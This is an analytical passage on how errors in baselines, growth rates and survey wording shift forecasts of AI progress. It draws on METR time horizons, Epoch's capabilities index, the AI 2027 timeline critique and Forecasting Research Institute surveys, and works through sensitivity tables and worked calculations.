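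Ho and colleagues used much the same data and found a very similar break, a 1.95-fold speed-up in April 2024. This fell just short of the twofold increase they required to count an acceleration as detected. When they ran their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time on average. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, a detection would raise the probability of one from 50% to only 72%. The 38% may not apply to Epoch AI's later comparison of one line with two, which is a different test.

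### Checks on other series

The same article also found a break in METR's time horizons, but it came in October 2024 and the speed-up was only 40%. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) then compared eight kinds of curve on four series: the index, METR's time horizons, a mathematics index and a WeirdML index. It fitted each curve to the earlier data and measured how well the curve predicted the next six months.

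The first three series showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a straight line from 2023 onward. The best fit overall used separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, with a one-off jump between them and growth two to three times faster for reasoning models. In the September 2026 edition of the index, reasoning models gain 14 points a year and non-reasoning models gain 6. The jump matters for the April 2024 result because that fit used two lines that have to meet, so a jump in the data appears as a steeper slope. That may also be why the break comes five months before the first reasoning models.

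WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused on those conditions in recent training. Its results also start only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a real acceleration could have gone unnoticed.

These checks are not fully independent. The mathematics index shares FrontierMath and other tests with the main index. METR's tasks are separate but mostly involve software, and reinforcement learning works best in programming and mathematics because a computer can check the answers.

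A change in the mix of tests could therefore look like accelerating progress. Suppose ability in mathematics and coding rises steadily by 17 points a year, and ability in everything else by 5. If mathematics and coding make up a quarter of the tests, an index that averages all the tests rises by 8 points a year. If their share later grows to five-sixths, the index rises by 15 points a year, even though progress hasn't sped up in either group.

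Ho and colleagues tested their overall growth rate by leaving out random benchmarks, and it usually stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year. The result therefore didn't depend on any single benchmark, but a random selection would still reflect any drift in the full set towards mathematics and coding. A better check would be to hold the mix of subjects fixed over the whole period, or to fit each subject separately and see whether they all speed up. There is fairly good evidence that progress on mathematics and software tests sped up after reasoning models arrived, but the evidence for other kinds of work is weak.

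### What 15 points a year means

Fifteen points on the index is three-quarters of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A model that gained that much would go from 50% to 96% on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, but only to 77% on one with WeirdML's.

According to Epoch AI, a five-point gain on the index corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched, so a 15-point gain would mean roughly an eightfold increase. Individual models can deviate from this relationship. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both score 150 in the September edition, but METR's time horizon for Opus 4.5 is about 50% longer than for GPT-5.

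None of this means that a model does 15% more work or saves 15% more time. The index leaves out speed and price, and many of its benchmarks are unrealistic. Its points are equally spaced only in the formula, so a gain from 140 to 150 may not be worth as much to an employer as a gain from 150 to 160.

To forecast a particular kind of work, a forecaster has to test models with different index values on that work. Suppose a model with an index value of 150 can settle 20% of an insurer's claims without correction, and a model at 160 can settle 30%. The formula then gives a slope of 0.054, so another 15 points would raise the share to 49%. With ARC-AGI's slope, those 15 points would raise it to 91%. No benchmark in the index involves settling claims, so the forecaster has to measure the slope on real ones, preferably with more than two models.

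## Calculating how a baseline error changes a forecast

A baseline usually contains some error even after careful checking. The growth rate determines how far that error moves the forecast, and the calculation is short for anything that grows by a constant factor.

If the baseline is L, the target is T and the growth rate is g, the quantity reaches the target when L × e^(g × t) = T. Taking logarithms gives:

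time to target = (ln T − ln L) / g

With a doubling time instead of a growth rate, the same result is:

time to target = doubling time × log2(T / L)

If the true baseline is 20% lower than the forecaster thought, the quantity needs another log2(1 / 0.8) = 0.32 doublings to reach the target, so it gets there about a third of a doubling time later. That delay is the same however far away the target is. An error in the growth rate affects every doubling still to come, so it shifts the forecast date by more when the target is further away.

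### From 12 hours to a working month

METR estimated a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. A working month is about 167 hours, or 3.8 doublings more. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times, depending on where the trend starts:

| Trend starts in | Doubling time | Time from 12 to 167 hours | Arrival | Extra delay if the baseline is 20% lower |
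|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 89 days | 338 days | January 2027 | 29 days |
| 2023 | 131 days | 498 days | June 2027 | 42 days |
| 2019 | 196 days | 745 days | February 2028 | 63 days |

The choice of trend moves the date by more than a year, while the 20% cut moves it by one or two months. These doubling times are from January, before METR's March correction, so they are presumably a little too short.

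With a more distant target, the growth rate matters even more:

| Target | Doublings from 12 hours | Delay from a 20% lower baseline | Delay from a doubling time of 196 days instead of 131 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 3.8 | 42 days | 247 days |
| One working year | 7.4 | 42 days | 480 days |
| Three working years | 9.0 | 42 days | 583 days |

A forecaster can divide the error in the baseline level, measured in doublings, by the proportional error in the doubling time to get the number of remaining doublings above which the doubling-time error matters more. For example, a 20% cut to the baseline is 0.32 doublings, so a 10% error in the doubling time matters more when over 3.2 doublings remain.

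The starting level can still affect a forecast more than the growth rate does if the level is uncertain enough. METR's interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours, a range of 3.7 doublings. With a doubling time of 131 days, the model's successors would reach a time horizon of one working month after 663 days from the low end and 175 days from the high end. Varying the doubling time instead, across METR's interval of 107 to 161 days, gives a narrower range of 406 to 612 days.

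METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) recalculated the Opus 4.6 horizon in several other ways. In days, at the 131-day doubling time, the alternatives come to:

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 h 59 min | – |
| Cap all task lengths at eight hours | 10–15% lower | 20–31 days |
| Use a different curve | up to 35% lower | up to 81 days |
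| Adjust for noise in the task times | 7 h 38 min | 85 days |
| Use only private tasks | 7 h 11 min | 97 days |
| Use only private tasks and adjust for noise | 5 h 20 min | 153 days |

The longest estimated task lengths tend to be overestimates, so the noise adjustment lowers the horizon. METR can't rule out that frontier models need no adjustment, or that their horizons should be cut by 60%.

The result for private tasks has a different cause. Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor on a few public tasks that involve optimising machine-learning code, and on one of them the success rate rose from 0% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the tasks, and METR suspects that the gap mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect one model's horizon. Leaving those tasks out therefore wouldn't clearly correct an error, but it would have been reasonable and would have moved the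 forecast by three months.

### How the latest point changes the trend

Forecasters usually fit the rate to a series that includes the baseline as its latest point, so an error in the baseline changes both the level and the rate.

A least-squares line gives each point influence in proportion to its distance from the average date, so the first and last points have the most. For n evenly spaced points, the distance of the last from the average is (n − 1) / 2, and the squared distances add up to n(n² − 1) / 12. Dividing one by the other gives the effect of an error e in the last logarithm:

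change in slope = 6e / (n(n + 1))

With three points, a baseline error changes the slope by half the size of the error. With six points it changes the slope by a seventh of the error, and with 20 points by a seventieth.

Suppose the true number of models per year starts at 100 and grows 18% a year, reaching 229 in the sixth year. If an inventory has recorded only 160 of those 229 because of reporting lag, its count for that year is 30% too low.

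1. The error in the last logarithm is ln(0.7) = −0.357.
2. With six points, the slope changes by −0.357 / 7 = −0.051.
3. The true slope is ln(1.18) = 0.166, so the fitted slope is 0.115, or growth of about 12% a year.
4. Five years after the last count, the true value is 523. The fitted line gives 337, which is 36% too low.

A forecaster who starts from the recorded 160 instead of the fitted line, and applies the same 12% growth rate, gets 284, which is 46% too low. In this simplified example, dropping the sixth year would recover the true 18% rate exactly. An error of 30% isn't extreme, since the AI Index's first total for 2024 was 38% below its second.

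An error in one model's time horizon can change both the starting level and the trend of a forecast. Suppose a forecaster fits a trend to six models released at even intervals over a year, and gets a doubling time of 131 days with the last model's horizon estimated at 12 hours. If that horizon should have been 7 hours 11 minutes, the corrected doubling time is 162 days. The predicted wait for a horizon of one working month rises from 498 days to 733. The lower starting level accounts for 97 of the extra 235 days, and the slower trend accounts for the rest.

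Some trends have rested on very few data points. METR's original 2025 report suggested that time horizons might have begun doubling every three to five months in 2024. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* calls this estimate "pretty speculative" because it was based on only six data points.

METR's change of task suite in January lowered GPT-4's time horizon and raised GPT-5's. GPT-4 is at the start of the trend since 2023 and GPT-5 is near its end, so both revisions made the fitted line steeper, and the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. The shorter doubling time alone moves the forecast date for a horizon of one working month about 130 days earlier, three times the effect of a 20% change in the baseline.

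The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. GPT-4 is nearer the middle of that longer series, where revising a value changes the slope less, and METR kept the old values for the three earliest models. The old and new trends also use somewhat different sets of models, so the revised values may not explain the whole change.

METR describes the fall in doubling time from 165 days to 131 as progress that is 20% more rapid. A doubling time about 20% shorter means a growth rate 26% higher, because the rate is proportional to one divided by the doubling time. A forecast that raises the growth rate by only 20% will therefore project too slow a trend.

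### Errors that every point shares

A bias that is the same on every task, such as uniformly fast testers, shifts METR's trend line without changing its slope.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how errors in the human completion times affect METR's results. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people raises or lowers the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at 131 days per doubling, the forecast date for reaching a time horizon of one working month moves 157 days earlier or later.

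Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%. METR's adjustment for noise lowers the Opus 4.6 horizon by 36%. If the two corrections don't overlap, applying both would give a figure 6–18% below the published one. Applying only one could give a less accurate figure than applying neither.

Stronger testers may have done the harder tasks, which might bias the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler could not test this. Suppose the times are right for four-minute tasks, but a task that took METR's testers 12 hours would take a typical programmer 24. Growth from four minutes to 12 hours is 7.5 doublings, and growth to 24 hours is 8.5. Fitting the extra doubling into the same period would make the true doubling time 12% shorter, or 116 days instead of 131. Checking for this bias would require METR to release data on who did which tasks.

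### Chains of estimates

Many baselines are products of several estimates. Training compute, for example, can come from the number of chips, the length of the run and the utilization. Multiplying numbers adds their logarithms, and independent errors in those logarithms combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

combined error = √(e1² + e2² + e3²)

If each of the three inputs could be wrong by a factor of 1.5, each error is ln(1.5) = 0.405 on a log scale. The combined error is 0.70, or about a factor of two. This is smaller than the sum of the three errors because an input that is too high often partly offsets one that is too low.

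Shared errors compound in full. If all three inputs come from one source that exaggerates each by a factor of 1.5, their product is too high by a factor of 1.5³, or about 3.4. A forecaster therefore has to check where each number came from before combining error ranges.

Forecasts that agree with each other may share a baseline error. Suppose several people forecast the number of large models in 2028 from one inventory. The inventory is off by a factor of 1.5, and each forecaster's method adds an independent error of the same size. Each forecast is then typically off by a factor of 1.77, and the average of three by a factor of 1.6. Adding more forecasts won't bring the average's typical error below a factor of 1.5, because they all contain the same mistake about the inventory. The forecasts of models above 10^26 FLOP by Kumar and Manning and by Epoch AI have this weakness.

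Readers can easily miss that one measure has been converted into another. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Benjamin Todd, the founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. The conversion relies on the past relationship between index scores and METR's horizons. If METR's task times are wrong, Todd's estimate is wrong in the same direction, so it can't confirm the level of METR's horizons.

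### Is the gap with real work a wrong level or a wrong rate?

Naam argues that horizons measured on tests greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. Using internal company data, he finds that models reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, which made it higher than the company's own. Horizons converted from index scores are 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google one, and the horizon in the original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too high.

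If the starting level were wrong but the growth rate were right, these gaps would cause a long but limited delay. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 661 days at 131 days per doubling. A factor of 100 is about 6.6 doublings, or about 870 days. Naam accepts that exponential growth closes such gaps quickly.

His stronger claim is that OpenAI's horizon on real work, measured at 80% success, grew far more slowly from June to October than the *AI 2027* scenario or METR's trend would imply. If the slower growth continued, the delay would keep growing and no adjustment to the baseline would correct for it.

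Four months is a short test, though. With a doubling time of 131 days, the expected growth in that time is a factor of 1.9, and a change in the work could hide much of it. For instance, researchers may give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, and not all of the added difficulty will show up in the estimated task length. The gap in level is too large to be explained this way, but another year of data could considerably change the evidence on the growth rate.

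### When each doubling is faster than the last

Everything above assumes a constant growth rate. Some forecasters expect growth to speed up, because AI might help to improve AI or because very long tasks might need few skills beyond those for shorter ones. A superexponential model can represent this by making each doubling take a fixed percentage less time than the one before.

If the first doubling takes time D and each later one takes 10% less, the total is:

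D + 0.9D + 0.81D + … = D / (1 − 0.9) = 10D

An infinite series of doublings takes ten times as long as the first doubling. If the first takes 131 days, the horizon becomes infinite after 1,310 days, or about 3.6 years, regardless of its starting value.

The baseline then has surprisingly little influence. Suppose the target is ten working years, or about 20,000 hours, and the forecaster believes that the current horizon is 12 hours. With constant growth the target is 1,402 days away, and with 10% acceleration it is 886 days away. If the true starting horizon is lower, the delay is:

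| True baseline | Delay with constant growth | Delay with 10% acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Half as long | 131 days | 42 days |
| 100 times shorter | 870 days | 213 days |
| A million times shorter | 2,611 days | 372 days |

A horizon a million times shorter than 12 hours is about 0.04 seconds. Under the formula, a system with that horizon will do ten years' work about three and a half years from now, which few people would believe. The formula gives this result because the first doubling takes 131 days whatever the starting horizon. A model that linked the doubling time to the horizon already reached would depend more on the baseline.

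Changing the percentage by which doubling times shrink can move the forecast date by more than a year, even if the measurements stay the same. For the same target and a 12-hour baseline, the forecast is 1,107 days if each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, and 720 days if each takes 15% less.

The timeline model behind *AI 2027* allowed for this kind of growth. One part of it, called time horizon extension, forecast when horizons would become long enough for a superhuman coder, an AI system better than the best human programmers. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) raises many objections to the model. titotal, a computational physicist, notes that the model has only about 300 lines of code, which made it fairly easy to test.

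*The practical value of flawed models*, a largely admiring response to the critique, says that much of the critique is about the superexponential curve. Its author had found the curve suspicious when trying out the code and had set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero, but had missed how strangely the curve behaved.

The model's developers accepted some of this. In AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, they acknowledge "important limitations and a few outright errors". Correcting every problem found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029, using the parameters of Eli Lifland, one of the developers. This 27-month delay involved no new data about AI. It combines the effects of all the fixes, so it doesn't show how much came from the curve.

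*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* still disagrees with most of the objections and says that the real mistakes don't make the model bad. It also argues that the alternative to a model is intuition, and that using both is better than intuition alone. This is a fair defence of building the model, but a forecast that moves by more than two years when its errors are fixed should come with a wide range.

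It is hard to tell from past data whether growth in time horizons is accelerating. METR found that an exponential curve fitted horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. But mild acceleration is hard to detect because its effect is small compared with the uncertainty in the measurements. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, after four doublings the horizon is only 1.5 times as long as constant growth would have made it, and METR's intervals for single models often extend by a factor of two either way. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* describes this problem.

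### Errors in an earlier growth rate

In November 2026, METR published the results of 11 weeks inside Anthropic. Its baseline was a growth rate, the pace of Anthropic's progress from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's capability index had since risen 1.9 times as fast as that baseline, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR thought the true speed-up could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

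These factors would shorten a 967-day forecast that assumed the old pace to between 322 and 744 days. The ratio is also only as reliable as the earlier rate, and METR warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually low. If the normal pace was 25% faster than METR measured, the speed-up falls from 1.9 to 1.5.

The choice of model also depends on what caused the acceleration, because a superexponential model is justified if the speed-up feeds on itself but not if it was a one-off jump. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and was confident that faster compute growth was not responsible. But Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. Outsiders can't resolve the disagreement because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most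 useful.

Some forecasts nevertheless moved a long way. Zvi's *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* recorded that Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, had moved his median to 2028 by mid-2025. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as saying that the intelligence explosion now seems likely to happen in 2027 "after all".

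In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi thinks shorter timelines are right but asks whether people should be so sensitive to the exact points on Anthropic's graph. He also warns that small changes in acceleration can shift dates dramatically, as in the 5% and 15% cases above.

### Separating new evidence from new definitions

A forecast can change because of new measurements or because the forecaster changed the target. The AI Futures Project's April 2026 update lowered the required horizon from three years to one. That removes log2(3) = 1.6 doublings, which moves the forecast date 208 days earlier at a doubling time of 131 days, even if no AI model has improved.

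To separate the causes, a forecaster can make the changes one at a time. The figures here are illustrative and are not the update's own:

| Step | Baseline | Doubling time | Target | Time to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old forecast | 6 hours | 165 days | 3 years | 1,645 days |
| New baseline | 12 hours | 165 days | 3 years | 1,480 days |
| New doubling time | 12 hours | 131 days | 3 years | 1,175 days |
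| New target | 12 hours | 131 days | 1 year | 967 days |

The new measurements shorten the forecast by 470 days and the new target shortens it by another 208, for a total of 678. This split depends somewhat on the order of the changes, because changing the target first, while the doubling time is still 165 days, would shorten the forecast by 262 days instead of 208. Both figures are worth giving when they differ much.

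A lower target may be justified, for example if a system that can do a year's work seems able to do three years' work as well. But it is a judgement about what the task requires, and readers who disagree with it need to be able to remove it and see that the forecast would have moved by 470 days without it.

The same method can show why a forecast missed. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra noted that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She soon called her software forecasts much too conservative. Starting from five hours, a doubling time of 131 days gives 34 hours after a year, and a doubling time of 89 days gives 86 hours. Raising the baseline from five hours to six would have added less than four hours to her projection, so the choice of trend mattered far more than the baseline.

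### Publishing a sensitivity table

A single date hides all of this, but a small table can show it. This one gives the number of days from the release of Opus 4.6 until a model reaches a horizon of 167 hours:

| Baseline | 89-day doubling | 131-day doubling | 196-day doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours (low end of METR's interval) | 451 | 663 | 992 |
| 7.2 hours (private tasks only) | 404 | 595 | 890 |
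| 12 hours (published estimate) | 338 | 498 | 745 |
| 66 hours (high end of METR's interval) | 119 | 175 | 263 |

The table needs a note giving the date and version of each measurement, the success rate, and the period each growth rate is based on. For this table, the note would list Time Horizon 1.1, 50% success, a baseline from after the March correction, and doubling times from before it. If the target could be disputed, the forecaster can add that doubling the target delays every date by one doubling time.

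Superexponential growth should have its own table, with the first doubling time on one axis and the percentage by which each doubling time shrinks on the other. If it were another column in this table, readers could mistake a different theory of progress for a slightly faster rate.

The 12 cells aren't equally likely, and the baseline and doubling time aren't independent. If the 12-hour estimate is too high, the trends that include it are too steep, so a lower baseline tends to go with a longer doubling time. A forecaster who wants a probability range should correct the data point and refit the trend each time, instead of treating the corners of the table as limits.

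Later measurements can also support more than one cell of the table. If Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours refers to 50% success, its midpoint is 1.5 doublings above a 12-hour baseline. About nine months had passed since Opus 4.6, so the doubling time would be about 180 days, which looks like a slowdown from 131 days. With a 7.2-hour baseline, the same estimate implies a doubling time of about 123 days and no slowdown.

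## Setting and grading baselines in forecasting surveys

Forecasting survey writers have to decide what information to give respondents. A question about a benchmark usually includes the best score so far, its date, some history and the source that will determine the answer. Many respondents will reason from those numbers, so one mistake can affect hundreds of forecasts.

### What a question tells respondents

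The Manifold prediction market *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* (2025) asks for the longest 50% time horizon of any model released by 31 August 2026. It gives the record as of August 2025 as GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes. It also shows the trend that different answers imply. An answer of 12 hours, for example, would mean that the time horizon had doubled about every 5.3 months. The market resolves according to METR's figures, after a two-month wait for late results.

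In January 2026, METR used a new task suite and raised its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon to 3 hours 34 minutes. From that starting point, a doubling time of 7.3 months is enough to reach 12 hours. A trader who expected horizons to double every seven months would have chosen about eight hours under the question's conversion. Starting from the revised figure, she would have chosen between 12 and 13 hours, even though neither GPT-5 nor her view of the trend had changed.

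The date of a record matters because progress continues after it. If a record is three months old when a survey opens and a respondent treats it as the value on opening day, her forecast leaves out three months of growth. At a doubling time of 131 days, it will be 38% too low.

Some questions have no outside source to settle them. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts). One early question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and asked what share of the panel would eventually choose each one. The Institute first reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios, then corrected this after readers objected (discussion under the Institute's *Introducing LEAP*).

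Suppose a respondent gives rapid progress a 30% chance. She expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. Her estimate of the share of the panel that will choose "rapid" should be 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 20 = 38%, and nobody can recover the 30% from the 38% alone.

*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* also objects to the scenarios themselves, because even the slow one included a household robot much like one that forecasters on the site Metaculus expected in mid-2032. Respondents who expected less than "slow" progress had no option to choose.

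### The survey of April and May 2026

LEAP's eighth survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey launched. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

On 8 May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3 hours 6 minutes. That was already above the public's median forecast for December and 18 minutes below the experts'.

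The Institute doesn't say how many people had answered by then. 18 of the survey's 22 days came before 8 May, so if answers arrived evenly, about 82% of respondents could not have seen the new result. But surveys often get many answers just before they close, and some late respondents may not have checked METR's page. The medians therefore combine answers from people who knew about the new record and people who didn't, in unknown proportions.

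The best published time horizon on 20 April was 1.5 hours, but Mythos Preview, which METR had evaluated in March, had a horizon twice as long.

Growing from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the 255 days between the survey's launch and the end of the year takes a doubling time of 216 days. This table compares that with METR's two longer trends, assuming that 80% horizons grow as fast as 50% horizons:

| Horizon on 20 April | 131-day doubling | 196-day doubling | 216-day doubling |
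|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | 5.8 hours | 3.7 hours | 3.4 hours |
| 3.1 hours | 11.9 hours | 7.6 hours | 7.0 hours |

The experts' median is close to the result of extending METR's trend since 2019 from a starting value of 1.5 hours. An expert who expected the same growth but started from the newer value would have answered about seven hours. The old baseline may therefore have halved the forecast for this question.

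The survey also asked when a model would reach eight hours at 80% success. Combined with the forecasts for the end of 2026, the answers imply very different growth rates before and after that date:

| Group | Implied doubling time to end of 2026 | Median year for eight hours | Implied doubling time after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 216 days | 2030 | 2.4 to 3.2 years |
| Superforecasters | 209 days | 2028 | 10 to 20 months |
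| Public | 255 days | 2037 | 7 to 8 years |

If the experts' growth rate for 2026 had continued, models would have reached eight hours in September 2027. Many experts may expect a sharp slowdown, or they may have answered the two questions without comparing them. Medians can also hide the reasoning of individual respondents. But a baseline that was too low by about one doubling can't by itself explain a gap of more than two years, so experts' views about the trend must matter too.

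### Fifteen programming problems

In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts on the best score AI would reach on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert predicted.

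That comparison is less clear than it looks. According to a comment on the Institute's post, the relevant set had only 15 problems. When the Institute wrote the question, the top four models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. The experts' 14% amounted to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five.

*LiveCodeBench Pro* describes a benchmark whose makers continuously update it with new contest problems to limit contamination. GPT-5.2's 33% is from the set for the third quarter of 2025, and a later set could be harder. The Institute acknowledges this but says the question will still settle at 33% or more, which implies that the best score on any set counts.

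A rule like that favours high scores. If a model can solve 20% of such problems, it has a 16% chance of solving at least five in a set of 15. Over four quarterly sets, it has a 51% chance of doing so at least once. Respondents who predicted a typical score would have answered too low even if they judged the models correctly.

The experts still seem to have underestimated progress. A model that could solve only 14% of such problems would get five or more right about 5% of the time. In the Institute's earlier research, experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on three other benchmarks, MATH, MMLU and QuaLITY.

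### Risk with and without a capability

In risk surveys, the baseline is often itself an opinion. In 2025 the Institute published a survey in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the annual risk, for 2028, of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. They first estimated the risk without conditions, then under various assumptions, including 13 scenarios in which AI had reached a stated capability.

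In one scenario in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, an AI model matches the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory experiments. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3% without conditions and 1.5% if a model achieved this by early 2026.

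Most respondents expected models to reach that level after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had already done so in April 2025, in a test that the Institute ran with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. According to the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the researchers ran this test after collecting the forecasts, because the 1.5% estimate had made the threshold look important. Respondents apparently had to guess how close models were to the threshold.

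The 0.3% was therefore out of date soon after respondents gave it. For a single forecaster whose answers are consistent, the unconditional estimate is an average over both possibilities:

overall risk = p × risk with the capability + (1 − p) × risk without it

If the overall risk is 0.3% and the risk with the capability is 1.5%, then p, the probability that the model has the capability, can be at most 20%, even if the risk without the capability is zero. Learning that the model has the capability would raise p to 100% and, if the forecasts are taken literally, the overall risk to 1.5%.

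However, the Institute would have to ask the experts again to know whether 1.5% is the new baseline. An expert who learns that a model passed the test five years early may decide that the test was easier than it seemed and that passing it is weaker evidence of the ability to cause an epidemic.

The estimated risk of 0.4% with safeguards should be compared with a baseline of 1.25%, not the 1.5% that the abstract gives just before it. In the Institute's summary, 1.25% is the median risk in a different scenario, in which AI has enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. That risk falls to 0.4% with protections against misuse of models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA.

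*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that the annual risk of a lone terrorist causing an epidemic might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. Its scenario assumes that AI lets another 10% of science and engineering undergraduates synthesise pathogens as complex as influenza, and that a study of the other steps in an attack also finds significant effects. The proportional increase is similar to the Institute's, but the starting risk is a third as high and covers a narrower kind of event. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes calibrating such estimates against real outcomes as a key unsolved problem, and notes that even the human baseline is uncertain because groups of experts disagree.

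### When forecasters expected too much

In another study, respondents overestimated how much AI would help novices with laboratory work. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the results of a randomised trial in which novices attempted three laboratory tasks. The median forecasts were that 27% of novices with access to language models and 12% of those with only the internet would complete all three. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%.

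The trial had 153 participants, so those percentages correspond to four successes among 77 people and five among 76. These results are consistent with a true success rate of 2% to 13% for novices with language models. The forecast of 27% was too high even if the true rate was 13%.

Three months later, Parry and colleagues told respondents the result and asked again. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Respondents changed their forecasts about the trial far more. The median forecast for a repeat in 2026 with newer models was 7%, with half of the forecasts between 6% and 7.5%.

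The new forecasts are very close to the 5.2% that respondents had just seen. That may be reasonable, because a measured result should count for more than a guess. The study can't isolate the effect of the 5.2% figure, because respondents had also seen one another's forecasts and there was no comparison group that saw neither.

### Answers that age before publication

AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, collected answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. If time horizons double every 131 days, they grow about 30-fold in those 21 months. The answers show what researchers thought before any of that growth rather than what they think now, and "ten years from now" in them means 2034, not 2036.

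Researchers' opinions can change a lot in that time. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. In October 2023, that date was 13 years earlier, at 2047.

The delay also leaves people relying on older surveys. In *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, AlexChalk (2025) asked in July for survey results from 2024 or 2025 because the ones he knew of were a few years old. By then, AI Impacts had held its December answers for seven months, and it would not publish them for another 14. Publishing the simple medians within weeks and the full analysis later would avoid most of this problem.

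### Why forecasts come out too low

An outdated baseline explains much of the year-end forecasts in the April survey. It doesn't explain the LiveCodeBench Pro forecasts, because the top models had in fact solved only one problem each when the Institute wrote the question.

Forecasters who have a current baseline can still misjudge growth. In August 2021, forecasters recruited by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, knew that the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, was about 7%. They predicted 12.7% for June 2022, and the actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU, they predicted 57.1% and the actual score was 67.5%. However, results from 2022 are weak evidence of how people forecast now.

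Respondents may also anchor, or stay too close to the first number they see. The experts' forecast of 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro, one problem more than the record, could reflect either anchoring or a sincere belief in slow progress. Seeing the same number doesn't force respondents to agree, since the top quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030 on the same question. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from individual experts' own uncertainty.

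To separate anchoring from belief, researchers have to vary the information and hold everything else fixed. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) did something like this with panels of experts simulated by language models. For a question about ransom payments after cyberattacks, the background sheet listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 when one does. The question asked for the size of a payment, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from the product of those two figures, $165,000, and their estimates were too low. When the researchers reran the question with the intended quantity stated explicitly, the problem disappeared.

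That is a clear effect of how a baseline is worded, but people may not make the same mistake. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), a pilot study, asked eight experts and ten superforecasters for forecasts under several hypothetical test results. Respondents knew the results were hypothetical, so the pilot shows how much they think such evidence should matter. It does not show whether an arbitrary number would bias them.

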